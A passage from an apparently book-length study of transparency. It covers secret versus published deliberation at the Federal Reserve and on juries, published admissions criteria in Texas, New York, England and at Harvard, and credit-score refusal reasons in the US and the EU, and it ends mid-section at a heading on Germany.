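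Official votes showed much less disagreement than the discussions before them. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, found that under Greenspan members dissented in about 7.5% of official votes but disagreed about short-term interest rates roughly 30% of the time in discussion. She cites a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where the dissent rate was 40% in private conference votes and 9% in official decisions. The discussion may have persuaded some FOMC members, while others may have voted with the chairman despite still disagreeing.

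Meade and Stasavage, in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), studied meetings from 1989 to 1997. Greenspan proposed an interest rate and the others responded, so the researchers could code whether each member disagreed with him. Members were less likely to disagree after 1993, even allowing for economic conditions. Dissent in the official votes, which had always been public, didn't change, as one would expect if publication caused the change in discussion. Members also became less likely to object in discussion and then vote for the proposal.

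This supports the claim about candour, but the evidence on changing minds is harder to interpret. A member who objects and then votes in favour may have changed their mind during the debate, or may have thought another dissenting vote was pointless.

### Better preparation, less debate

Hansen and colleagues used the same event to look for both a benefit and a harm of publication. Members who expect outsiders to judge them may prepare better, or they may play safe and agree with everyone else. The researchers expected preparation to show mainly in the first part of each meeting, when members present their views of the economy after weeks of study. They thought conformity was more likely in the second part, when members respond to the chairman's proposal and to each other.

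In that second part, the average member spoke about 30% more words after 1993 but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members seem to have replaced some conversation with prepared speeches. However, staff also began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993 and may have removed some short interruptions. The economy and the fashion for technical language were also changing.

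The researchers therefore compared members with different amounts of experience. A newcomer has more of a reputation to build than someone who has worked at the Federal Reserve for decades, so publication should affect the newcomer more. The table shows how much more behaviour changed for a member with 20 fewer years of experience, as a percentage of the average before 1993.

| | Views of the economy | Debate on interest rates |
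|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | No clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −52% |

Newer members also covered a wider range of topics than veterans in the first part of the meeting and a narrower range in the second. In the debate on interest rates, their language became less like that of members who disagreed with Greenspan, although the effect was small. When the researchers used a direct coding of who had disagreed, they found no significant difference between newer members and veterans.

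Hansen and colleagues weighed the better preparation against the lost debate by measuring influence, based on whether other members later took up the topics a person had raised. Newer members became more influential after 1993, and their influence on what Greenspan talked about at the next meeting rose by 2% to 12% relative to veterans, depending on the measure. The researchers conclude that the gain in preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity. But a member can set the topic of a discussion and still be wrong about it, and the researchers acknowledge that their results don't show that monetary policy improved.

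Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, try to answer that harder question. They analyse 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. They also find that disagreement fell after 1993, by about 10 percentage points among governors, from 29%, and by about 4 points among regional presidents. But they estimate that members became more likely overall to recommend the right policy. Recommendations improved in recessions and got worse in booms.

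In their model, disagreement disappears mainly because members who favour high or low interest rates hide this preference when outsiders can see their individual recommendations. A member who wants to look competent and unbiased has to recommend what a competent, unbiased person would. This is close to Elster's civilizing hypocrisy, and it suggests that some of the lost disagreement wasn't worth keeping.

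However, the researchers had no independent list of correct decisions, so they used a model to infer the right policy from economic forecasts and the pattern of members' recommendations. Their result therefore depends on the model's assumptions. They also found a drawback that fits the claim about pressure. After 1993, regional presidents became more sensitive to unemployment in their own districts and argued for lower rates when local unemployment was above the national average. They made more mistakes when economic conditions differed more between regions.

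### Paying people to look well informed

Researchers can't see what central bankers privately know, so Fehrler and Hughes (2016) simulated committees in a laboratory for *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*. They had 132 students in Zurich play 20 rounds in groups of three, each made up of two committee members and an observer.

In each round, a coin toss determined whether a jar was blue or red, and the two-member committee had to say which it was. Each member had a 25% chance of being well informed, which meant receiving a ball of the same colour as the jar. Otherwise, their ball matched the jar only 55% of the time. The members then compared colours, chatted for 90 seconds and voted. The committee chose blue unless both members voted red.

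An observer estimated the probability that each member was well informed, and members earned more when their estimate was higher. They earned nothing for a correct decision. The researchers varied what the observer could see before making the estimates.

| What the observer saw | Errors when the jar was blue | Errors when the jar was red | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the group's decision | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
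| The decision and each vote | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| The votes and the whole conversation | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

When the jar is red, one member may be well informed and have a red ball, while the other has a blue ball that tells him very little. In private, the second member can admit this and vote red with his partner. If the observer is reading the chat, the admission costs him money, and so does changing his vote, because a well-informed person would have no reason to change. If he sticks to blue, the group gets it wrong. Groups like this never made a mistake when the observer saw only the decision, but they were wrong 45% of the time when the observer saw everything. In theory, the second figure should have been 100%, which means that many people were more honest than their pay encouraged them to be.

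Fehrler and Hughes found that publishing only the votes produced almost as many errors as publishing everything. They had expected it to do no harm, since members could still talk freely in private. A committee that closes its discussion but publishes how each member voted, as the Federal Reserve did before 1993, may therefore lose much of the benefit of closing it.

Publicity also reduced errors when the jar was blue, because members who stuck to their own colours rarely agreed on red. Someone who mainly wants to avoid wrongly departing from the default might therefore prefer an open committee. A criminal jury that must be unanimous to convict has a similar default, although a divided jury usually leads to a retrial instead of an acquittal.

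The experiment clearly isolates the harm publicity does, but it couldn't show the main benefit that Hansen and colleagues found, better preparation, because the students had nothing to prepare. They also had no reason to care whether the group was right, whereas most jurors and central bankers presumably care.

### What a closed room can hide

Secrecy protects careless and prejudiced discussion along with frank discussion. In *Tanner v. United States* (1987), jurors reported that others on the jury had drunk alcohol at lunch, used drugs and fallen asleep during the trial. The Supreme Court upheld a lower court's refusal to let the jurors testify about this. American courts generally won't hear evidence from jurors about their deliberations, with exceptions for matters such as bribery and outside information.

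The court added an exception in *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017). Two jurors had told the defence that a third had argued for conviction because the defendant was Mexican. The court held that when a juror clearly says he relied on racial stereotypes to convict, a judge may look into it. The judge can examine the deliberations only after the verdict and only for a serious reason, so jurors can still speak freely about the evidence. But the exception depends on a juror reporting what happened, and a prejudiced juror who says nothing revealing will escape notice.

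Publishing every word wouldn't expose him either, because he could give an acceptable reason and vote the same way, much as participants in the experiments on constructed criteria justified their preference for a male police chief. A decision-maker can reduce this danger by fixing its criteria before it starts deliberating in private. The people deliberating should then be free to change their minds about the applicant, but not about how much a paid bill counts. An outside auditor can also compare results across groups without reading the discussion.

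Secrecy also doesn't protect participants from pressure by their colleagues. Hansen and colleagues repeat a remark by Lawrence Roos, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, that a young president with a career to think about "tends to be more moderate in his opposition to Governors". A junior loan officer may defer to her manager in private and speak more freely if someone independent is present.

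In *Secret Government* (2021), the philosopher Brian Kogelmann accepts that closed deliberation has drawbacks like these. He argues that legislators should deliberate in secret, but only if outsiders have specific ways to hold them to account and there is a suitable method of choosing who takes part.

### Publishing the record later

Delaying publication lets people think aloud without an immediate reaction, and still lets outsiders check their work eventually. But it doesn't remove the effect of an audience. Members of the Federal Reserve's committee changed their behaviour even though outsiders wouldn't read their words for five years. A regional president's term is also five years, so a transcript can appear while its speakers are still in office or looking for their next job.

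A longer delay before disclosure should protect candour better, but it leaves fewer people to hold to account. Madison's notes on the 1787 convention were published in 1840, after every delegate had died.

Hansen and colleagues describe how the Bank of England's interest-rate committee came to spend the first day of its meetings in open debate and the second reading out prepared statements. In 2015 the bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not of the first. The researchers favour this arrangement because expecting publication gives members a reason to prepare their statements carefully, while the first day's debate remains private. The drawback is that historians will learn how members defended their final positions but not what changed their minds.

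Publishing only part of a discussion may also encourage members to move anything awkward into the unpublished part. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in 1996, recalled that Greenspan would visit the governors individually in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. A rule about transcripts can't cover these private conversations. They probably don't explain Hansen and colleagues' results, though, because the effects were stronger when the researchers left out the governors.

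Delayed disclosure works best for a body that makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, because people can use old records to judge its methods and improve later decisions. It is much less useful to someone affected by a single decision. If a defendant serves three years in prison, a five-year delay would end two years after her release. She needs to know the reasons for the decision while she can still appeal, and if something went badly wrong during deliberation, she needs a judge who can investigate it then.

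## What happened when admissions criteria were published or withheld?

A pupil who learns at 13 how universities will choose their students has four years to respond, while one who learns on results day can only complain or appeal. Schools and universities have disclosed criteria at both times and at several in between, but nobody has run an experiment that varies only the timing.

### A rule that Texas pupils knew years ahead

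In 1996 a federal court ruling led Texas to stop considering race in admissions to its public universities. The legislature responded with a rule that, from 1998, let anyone who graduated in the top 10% of their high school class attend any public university in the state, including the two flagships, the University of Texas at Austin and Texas A&M. Because each school had its own cutoff, legislators hoped the rule would help pupils at weaker schools, who were more likely to be poor, black or Hispanic.

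A pupil who would miss the top 10% at a competitive school might reach it at a weaker one. Choosing the weaker school for this reason is gaming, because it raises her class rank without changing her ability. To look for this, Cullen, Long and Reback (2013), in *Jockeying for position*, followed six year groups from 8th to 10th grade, three from before the rule and three from after. They used test scores to estimate each pupil's chance of reaching the top 10% at every high school in her district, then measured whether pupils became more likely to choose schools where that chance was better. Scores across the state were converging for other reasons, so they held each school's standard at its level in the first year.

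The rule led more than 140 pupils in each year group to choose a different high school. That is a tiny share of all pupils, but about 5% of those who probably wanted to attend a flagship and could greatly improve their chances by switching. An earlier draft gave a figure of "as many as 25 percent". The later version also includes a ratio of about a quarter, but that ratio compares the pupils who switched with those a flagship would otherwise have rejected. Pupils couldn't know in 8th grade whether they would be in that group.

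Pupils who switched accepted schools with poverty rates about 22 percentage points higher, and many stayed at their neighbourhood school instead of going to a selective one. Black pupils were the most likely to switch, but most of the pupils who lost places in the top 10% as a result were also black or Hispanic. Cullen and colleagues estimate that about 20% of the white pupils who switched pushed a black or Hispanic pupil out of the top 10%, while minority pupils who switched displaced no white pupils on average. Gaming the rule therefore slightly undermined its purpose.

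These estimates are probably too low, because they miss families who moved house before 8th grade. They also don't measure improvement, because data on who changed schools can't show whether a pupil stayed at her school and studied harder to reach the top 10%.

The rule helped mainly by telling pupils that they would get in. Between 1992 and 1997, Austin had rejected only 3% of Texan applicants from the top 10% of their class, so most of these pupils would have got in without the rule if they had applied. Kapor (2024), in *Transparency and Percent Plans*, estimates that the rule raised their chance of attending a flagship by 9.1 percentage points, and that two thirds of this increase came from information. To separate the effect of information from that of the guarantee itself, he compared pupils with top test scores on either side of the 10% line. Both groups were almost certain to get in,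 so if those above the line applied more often, the likely reason was that they knew they would be admitted.

Pupils at poorer schools had been the most uncertain about their chances. The students the rule attracted earned better university grades than those they displaced. Kapor also simulated a guarantee based on the universities' usual weights for grades and test scores, and it improved academic results too. This suggests that the clear promise mattered more than the choice of class rank. These results come from a model of how pupils apply, fitted mainly to a 2002 survey, so they depend on the model's assumptions about what pupils believed. For everyone outside the top 10%, Austin listed the components of its "personal achievement index" but never published the weights.

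### Law schools and the ranking formula

The magazine *U.S. News* ranks American law schools with a published formula. Ederer and colleagues report that in 2013 the formula gave a weight of 40% to reputation, 25% to the selectivity of admissions, 20% to graduates' jobs and 15% to faculty resources.

Some schools cut full-time places to rank higher. This works because selectivity depends partly on the median entrance test score. Suppose five students score 158, 160, 162, 166 and 170. Leaving out the two weakest raises the median from 162 to 166, although no student has improved. A school can improve its jobs figure by helping graduates find lasting legal work, or game it by hiring them for a few months. Schools also advertised their professors' research heavily, which is harder to classify because it may tell people about good work they had missed or just make the school better known.

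A law school can pay staff to study the U.S. News ranking formula every year, while few families can pay someone to study admissions criteria. A law school can also refuse to take part in the ranking. Yale and Harvard announced in November 2022 that their law schools would stop supplying data, and U.S. News changed its method soon afterwards. The known examples show that schools gamed the public formula, but not how many did so or whether they would have taught better under a secret one.

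### New York's lottery numbers

Each year, New York City assigns tens of thousands of pupils to public middle and high schools. Families list schools in order of preference, schools sort applicants into priority groups, and a random number decides between applicants in the same group. This random number became much more important in 2021, after the pandemic disrupted tests and grades.

The city at first refused to tell families their numbers. Amélie Marian, a computer scientist who worked with parent groups, describes the campaign that followed in *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability through Crowdsourcing*. Officials told parents that the numbers were long strings they wouldn't understand. Parents responded with requests under the state's freedom of information law. After the 2021 results, the city gave out numbers on request. It showed them to everyone about a week before the 2022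 deadline, and from the start of the next round.

Each number looks like "6ba829b3" followed by 24 more characters. Marian recognised it as base 16, which uses the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f. Families' results showed that the city compared the numbers character by character from left to right, with 0 the best. The first two characters can take 256 values, and 58 of them come before "3a", so an applicant whose number starts with "3a" is about 23% of the way down the list.

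That still didn't tell her which schools she could get into, because the city wouldn't publish past cutoffs. Marian asked families to report their numbers and results anonymously. Their reports gave a range for each school's cutoff, between the worst number that got an offer and the best number that didn't.

The survey showed that some published criteria counted for less than families thought. Pupils with bad lottery numbers thought their best chance was at schools that asked for essays, since a good essay might make up for a bad number. But at Beacon High School, a popular Manhattan school, applicants needed both a perfect assessment score and a lottery number starting with 6 or lower. Another school gave full marks to everyone who submitted an essay, so the lottery decided who got in. Pupils with no chance of admission still spent time writing essays, which teachers at Beacon then had to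 mark.

The city had said it would draw new numbers for waiting lists. By comparing notes, parents also came to suspect that it hadn't, and in July 2022 officials confirmed this for some schools. Pupils with bad numbers in the first draw therefore kept them on those schools' waiting lists.

Pupils normally can't game their number, because knowing it doesn't let them change it. But in 2022, a fault in the application website gave parents a new number if they cancelled an application and started again. The more common response to knowing the number was to choose different schools, which is neither gaming nor improvement but can still affect other applicants.

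*The Double-Edged Sword of Information* (Naghizadeh and Wang, 2026) shows how applicants can be worse off overall when they know the numbers that rank them for admission. Suppose Mia and Noah can each apply to only one of two schools, and each school has one place. Mia values the first school at 9 and the second at 1. Noah values them at 6 and 4. If neither knows their number, Noah applies to the second school, because a sure 4 is better than half a chance of 6, and Mia gets the first. If they know their numbers and Noah's is better, he takes the first school and Mia gets the second.

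| | Mia gets | Noah gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers hidden | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Numbers shown, Mia's is better | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Numbers shown, Noah's is better | 1 | 6 | 7 |

Showing the numbers raises Noah's average from 4 to 5 and lowers Mia's from 9 to 5. Naghizadeh and Wang find that disclosure can help or harm overall, depending on how much pupils' preferences differ. An earlier paper, *Making school choice lotteries transparent* (Huang and Zhang, 2025), supported the city's change of policy but assumed that all pupils rank the schools in the same order.

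Families also use their numbers to decide which schools to research. *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (Artemov and Pan, 2026) tested this in a laboratory. Three participants competed for one place at a school worth 30 Australian dollars. A second school had room for everyone and was equally likely to be worth 40 or 10 dollars to each participant, who could pay to find out which.

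Without research, a participant who is first in line would choose the first school, which is worth 30 dollars. Half the time, research would show that the second school is worth 10 dollars more, so the research is worth 5 dollars to her on average. A participant who is sure that the first school will be full gains nothing from research. In theory, telling participants only roughly where they stood would work best, because more of them would do research and some would then leave the popular school to others. In the laboratory, exact information worked best and no information worst, because participants who knew more made fewer mistakes. Some participants who were told their chances directly still made poor choices.

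Marian's survey mainly reached families who were already well informed. In 2022, about 7% of respondents were from low-income families, compared with about 72% of applicants in the city. Only 1.5% of the 2023 respondents failed to get a school on their list, while 7% of applicants citywide had failed to in each of the previous two years. Marian points out that these families chose to take part, so their success may not have come from knowing the numbers.

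The city now gives every high school applicant some of the help that the survey gave a few. According to NYC Public Schools' *Chances of an Offer*, economists re-ran the previous year's match 1,000 times with small changes. The application website uses the results to label an applicant's chance as low, medium or high at most schools, but not at those that require essays or auditions. Families may also see their chances too late. According to an admissions consultant interviewed for Chalkbeat's *Middle and high school admissions season is here* (2024), many families start visiting schools well before the chances come out in October.

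### Published rubrics and AI on both sides

New York's selective schools used to choose their own mix of grades, test scores and attendance. Most now follow common rules, and those that set essays or interviews publish how much each part counts. NYC Public Schools' *Assessments for Screened Schools* explains the calculation for autumn 2026. Pupils in the top group for grades get 100 points, and those in the next group get 90. At Beacon, grades and the essay each count for half. A pupil in the top group who scores 80 on the essay gets (100 + 80) ÷ 2 = 90, so a pupil in the second group needs 90 on the essay to get the same total.

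Pupils apply to Beacon in eighth grade, when their seventh-grade grades are already final. The essay is the only part they can still change, and Beacon publishes both the questions and the marking rubric. In the latest round as of 2025, 4,210 pupils competed for 282 places. Teachers told Chalkbeat (*AI, tutors, parents*, 2025) that they increasingly saw essays that scored well but didn't seem to be the work of 12- or 13-year-olds. They suspected help from AI, parents and paid tutors.

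The school kept its rubric public and made applicants write the essays in person. It also cut the essays' weight, which had been 80% according to an admissions consultant. Writing in person makes it harder to submit someone else's work, but a tutor can still prepare a pupil for questions known in advance. Practice that makes the pupil a better writer is improvement, though her parents may have had to pay for it, while memorising the tutor's essay is gaming. Nobody can tell from the teachers' suspicions how many pupils did either, or from high marks who wrote an essay.

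Universities have also begun to use AI to read applications. Virginia Tech announced in 2025 that software would check the scores human readers gave to applicants' short essays, and that a second person would review an essay if the two scores were far apart. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill faced criticism that year after its student newspaper reported that software was assessing the grammar and style of applicants' essays. Virginia Tech's applicants learned about the software before they wrote, but this didn't tell them which features of an essay would raise its score. Such a general notice is hard to game, but it may lead applicants to guess which features matter, like the participants in the experiment on hiding personal facts who paid to hide harmless answers.

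If a university's software resembles a public chatbot, applicants can ask the chatbot to mark their drafts and keep revising until the score stops rising. Applicants who know how to do this would have an advantage, and the university would find it hard to tell better writing from writing that merely suits the software. Neither university's announcement includes evidence of how often this happens.

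### England's grading formula, kept back until results day

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England. Universities still needed grades to confirm places, so the exam regulator, Ofqual, had to produce them another way.

Teachers gave each student a grade in each subject and ranked the students from strongest to weakest. A statistical model then calculated how many of each grade the school should get, mainly from its results in previous years, with an adjustment for how well its current students had done in earlier exams. These grades were assigned in rank order. If a school got two A* grades in physics, the third-ranked student couldn't have one, even if her teachers had given her an A*. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades because there was too little data to adjust them, which helped private schools, where such classes are more common.

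Students knew the outline of the method, since Ofqual had consulted on the principles in the spring and gave more details once the model was final. On 7 July the House of Commons Education Committee called on Ofqual to publish the model immediately so that others could examine it. Ofqual (2020) told the committee's chair in a letter on 6 August that it would withhold the full method until results day. It feared that people might work out results early, or that students might wrongly believe they knew theirs.

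Ofqual was concerned that publishing the formula would help people calculate results. This was reasonable, since someone who knew a school's past results and a student's rank could have estimated her grade. But the concern didn't apply to the model's error rates, which Ofqual could have published in July. Ofqual did not give gaming as a reason for withholding information, and gaming was hardly possible by then because teachers had submitted their grades and rankings in June.

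The full method and the accuracy figures appeared on 13 August with the results of A-levels, the exams most English students take before university. The model had lowered 39% of teachers' grades, and Tes, an education magazine, reports that its predictive accuracy was about 60% across all subjects. After four days of protest, the government and Ofqual gave students either their teachers' grade or the model's, whichever was higher.

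Earlier publication might not have prevented this. Jon Coles, a former senior education official, warned ministers in July that the approach could get hundreds of thousands of results wrong, and they went ahead. The House of Commons Education Committee later criticised Ofqual for not raising its own concerns when it gave evidence in June. Students learned how the model worked on the same day they got their grades, so nobody can tell how much of the anger was about secrecy and how much was about losing university places.

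Students had no chance to improve, because their schoolwork was already over. Schools could have gamed the process by submitting generous grades, and those grades stood once the government dropped the model. FE Week's *Ofqual and the exams fiasco* reports that an MP at a hearing in September asked for an analysis of how many schools "were gaming it". Ofqual's chair wouldn't publish the full data because it was confidential, but he wanted independent researchers to have secure access. Even with the data, it would be hard to tell gaming from honest optimism. A teacher with five students who each have a 70% chance of a B may predict a B for all five, although she would expect only three or four to get one.

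### What a lawsuit revealed about Harvard

American universities that considered race in admissions had a legal reason to be vague about their criteria. Kapor notes that from 2003 to 2023 they were not allowed to consider race through a publicly known formula or points system. Harvard's applicants knew that it looked at character as well as grades, but few could have known how its staff scored them.

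Students for Fair Admissions, a group that opposes the use of race in admissions, sued Harvard in 2014. The 2018 trial made public the university's instructions to its application readers, along with analyses of six years of applications. Readers rated each applicant from 1 (the best) to 6 on academic, extracurricular, athletic and personal qualities. A personal rating of 4 meant "bland or somewhat negative or immature". The evidence also showed how much being a recruited athlete or the child of a graduate improved an applicant's chances, and that the admissions dean kept a list of applicants of special interest, some of whom were related to donors.

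Asian American applicants to Harvard had higher academic ratings than white applicants on average, but lower personal ratings. The university's instructions had given application readers little guidance on how to assign the personal rating. Shortly before the trial, Harvard issued new instructions not to consider race when assigning it.

The two sides' economists analysed the same records and disagreed about whether Asian American applicants faced a penalty. The plaintiffs' expert left the personal rating out of his main model because he thought it was biased, and he found a penalty. Harvard's expert included the rating and found no significant penalty. A trial judge accepted Harvard's account in 2019, and the Supreme Court ruled against the university's use of race in 2023. The economists could measure the gap in ratings but couldn't determine from the data whether it came from bias among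 Harvard's readers, from teachers' references or from real differences in what applicants had submitted.

If Harvard had published the personal rating scale earlier, families who could pay for coaching might have used it to shape essays and references. But Harvard could have disclosed years earlier how much it favored the children of its graduates without any risk of gaming, because applicants can't change who their parents are. Other applicants could then have judged their chances more accurately before they applied.

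## What has credit scoring shown about giving reasons after a refusal?

Federal law in the United States has required lenders to explain refusals since the 1970s. Rejected borrowers usually get reasons within a month or so, whereas Harvard's rejected applicants had to wait for a lawsuit to learn how admissions readers had scored them.

She can also find out beforehand, in broad terms, what counts. FICO, the company behind the scores that most American lenders use, publishes five groups of factors and their rough importance: payment history (35%), amounts owed (30%), length of credit history (15%), new credit (10%) and the mix of credit types (10%). FICO keeps the formula secret. The percentages describe borrowers in general, so she can't use them to work out how many points she would gain by paying off a particular card.

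### Inside an American refusal letter

The letter is called an *adverse action notice*. Two laws, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, determine what it contains:

1. The lender owes the applicant a notice if it refuses her application. It also owes one if it closes her account, refuses to raise her credit limit, or offers her a smaller loan that she doesn't accept.
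2. It normally has 30 days from receiving her complete application to tell her its decision.
3. It must either give its main reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, it has another 30 days to answer.
4. If it relied on a credit report, it must name the bureau that supplied the report and tell her how to get a free copy and dispute mistakes. If it used a credit score, it must also give the score, the range of possible scores and usually up to four key factors that lowered hers.

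A lender that refuses an applicant can't just write that her score was too low or that she didn't meet its internal standards. It has to name factors, often with *reason codes*, standard phrases that a credit bureau or the lender's software attaches to a score. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, accepts two ways of choosing the factors. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed or for all applicants. It then reports the factors on which she fell furthest short.

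The applicant in the loan example scored 40 and needed 70. With some invented averages, the calculation looks like this:

| | Bills | Card balance | Years at address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her points | 36 | 0 | 4 |
| Average for people who just passed | 38 | 30 | 3 |
| Her shortfall against them | 2 | 30 | None |
| Average for all applicants | 34 | 15 | 6 |
| Her shortfall against them | None | 15 | 2 |

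Both methods give her card balance as the top reason. The first method gives her payment record as the second reason, while the other gives her years at one address. Both letters would be accurate, but she might respond to them quite differently.

The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "credit card balance" can be the whole explanation. She doesn't learn that the limit is 30%, that a low balance earns 30 points, or that those points alone would have got her the loan. Someone could work out this lender's three-factor formula from four letters, but a real score uses many more factors, so one number and a few reasons reveal much less.

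The letter is more useful for finding mistakes. When the Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 Americans check their credit reports, about one in four found an error that might affect their score. About one in 20 of all participants gained more than 25 points after disputing errors. Not all of them had been refused credit, but the study suggests that the free report may be as useful to an applicant as the list of reasons.

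### Complex models and the rules since 2025

If a credit score is a sum of points, a lender can find the reasons for a refusal by checking where the applicant lost points. In a more complex model, the effect of a card balance may depend on the applicant's income, her other debts and the age of her accounts. Software can estimate how much each feature contributed, but different methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

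The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that supervises consumer lending, announced in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even if they rely on complex algorithms. Regulation B includes a sample form with a checklist of common reasons. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that a lender may not tick items on this list when none of them accurately describes why it refused someone.

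The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The National Consumer Law Center, NCLC (2025), counts 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day, and WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* notes that they included multiple items on refusals by AI or complex credit models. The withdrawal did not change the law the circular interpreted, so a lender that uses a neural network still has to give its main reasons for a refusal, but it now has less official guidance on how specific those reasons must be. NCLC advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

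The CFPB then changed Regulation B itself. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) describes three main changes, which took effect on 21 July 2026. The new rule removes liability for *disparate impact*, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of the three alters the duty to give reasons.

But the first change affects what outsiders can do about a bad formula. A rule that looks neutral, such as one that gives points for years at one address, has a disparate impact if it harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. An applicant can't detect this from her own refusal letter, because it covers only her case. NCLC argues that the new rule contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators.

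### Borrowers who looked at their scores

Lenders send reasons partly so that people can do better next time. The best evidence that this kind of information changes behaviour comes from *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021), a field experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers. The lender, Sallie Mae, sent one group quarterly emails telling them that they could log on to its website and see their FICO score (NBER, *Borrowers Aware of FICO Scores Are Less Likely to Be Over-due*, 2019).

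The emails reduced late payments and raised scores by an average of 0.7 points, on a scale from 300 to 850. Quartz reports that the gain was 1.4 points for people who opened an email and 8.2 for people who went on to look at their score. If only those who looked changed their behaviour, the emails got about one recipient in 12 to look (0.7 ÷ 8.2).

People raised their scores at least partly by paying on time, which is a real improvement in their behavior. Sallie Mae achieved this without revealing any of FICO's weights. Emails that added information about why scores matter or what other borrowers were doing worked no better than the basic email.

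An email from a lender also reminds people that they owe it money, so the score may not account for the whole effect. Reminders don't always help. *Nudging credit scores in the field* found that text messages improved the payment patterns of Americans with middling scores but didn't raise those scores. People who started with high scores ended up with lower ones, because more of their debts went to collection. Neither experiment tested refusal letters. Someone a lender has just turned down has a stronger reason to act than someone who gets a routine email, but she may need money too urgently to spend a year improving her record.

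### Renting a stranger's credit history

American cardholders can add an *authorised user*, typically a spouse or child, who can spend on the card but isn't responsible for the debt. Credit bureaus often copy the account's whole history into that person's file.

In the 2000s, companies began selling places on strangers' credit card accounts, a practice known as *piggybacking*. The buyer paid the company, which passed on part of the fee to the cardholder, and an old account with a perfect record appeared in the buyer's credit file. The buyer usually never received the card. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission took action against one such company for exaggerating how much it could raise customers' scores. The company had charged them from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars.

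Suppose a buyer has one card, opened a year ago, with a $1,000 limit and a $900 balance. She pays to be added to a 19-year-old account with a $19,000 limit and a $100 balance.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average age of accounts | 1 year | 10 years |
| Total owed | $900 | $1,000 |
| Total credit limit | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Share of limit used | 90% | 5% |

A borrower who uses this trick is no more likely to repay a loan than before. She only needs to know that FICO's formula rewards old accounts and low balances, not the formula itself. People in the Nairobi phone experiment seemed to need the exact weights to game the rule, but American borrowers can pay someone who has tried the trick on many customers. Once such a market exists, keeping the weights secret does less to protect the score from gaming.

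In 2007 FICO announced that its next formula, FICO 08, would ignore authorised users. This would have ended piggybacking but also harmed families that really shared accounts. Economists at the Federal Reserve later found that roughly a third of people with a credit score had at least one authorised-user account. Many were married women whose husbands had opened the account. Regulation B requires lenders that consider credit history to include accounts that spouses share.

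In 2008, FICO reversed its decision to ignore authorised users in its new formula. The formula would count them but try to filter out those who had paid strangers to add them to their cards. FICO didn't publish how the filter recognises these buyers, and it had good reason not to. If sellers knew that the filter looked for different surnames or addresses, for instance, they could match buyers with cardholders accordingly. A family loses little by not knowing how the filter works, unless the filter wrongly treats a stepdaughter as a buyer. She then needs a way to correct the mistake, but if her refusal letter gives "length of credit history" as the reason, she can't tell from it that the filter was the cause.

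### Loan officers who tried again

Loan officers, as well as applicants, can game a score. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, studied almost a quarter of a million applications for retail loans. The bank's software calculated each rating entirely from *hard information*, meaning facts such as income. But officers entered those facts, and the bank rewarded them for the volume of loans they made.

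An officer could enter an applicant's details, see that the rating fell just short, change an entry and run the calculation again. Berg and colleagues tested whether officers did this by comparing applications just below the cutoff with those just above it. These applicants were much alike, but officers had a far stronger reason to try again with those below. The researchers found that officers did run multiple trials to get loans over the cutoff, and the same pattern appeared when the bank changed the cutoff.

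The extra trials seem to have included a good deal of gaming. Some of these officers may have been correcting typing errors, but honest corrections should make a rating more accurate, so they wouldn't explain why applications with more trials were more likely to end in default.

Like the piggybackers, the officers didn't need the weights. They could see the result as often as they liked, which was close to having the calculator that the Nairobi participants used. A bank could make this harder by checking payslips and locking the entries before it shows the rating. It could also flag applications that officers had scored several times for review, or reward officers for loans that people repay. Hiding the formula from applicants would have made no difference, because the people changing the data worked for the bank.

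### An Austrian phone contract

European law provides a different way to get an explanation. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes the case of CK, an Austrian customer whose mobile operator refused her a contract worth 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, even though her credit score was good. CK wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result.

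The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a credit-scoring case, C-203/22, in February 2025. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling as requiring an explanation that lets a person understand and challenge the decision. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* adds that the company must explain the procedure and principles it applied but doesn't have to disclose the algorithm. A complex formula wouldn't satisfy the court, since most people couldn't use it.

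In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far a change in her data would have changed the outcome. This is a counterfactual explanation, so it could give CK, the applicant, more information than an American reason code would. It could also reveal more to other people about where the cutoff lies.

Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. The court held that a company can't decide that for itself. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that the company must give the supposedly secret information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. American lenders usually avoid this argument because they only have to give a few reasons.

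### Germany publishes the points

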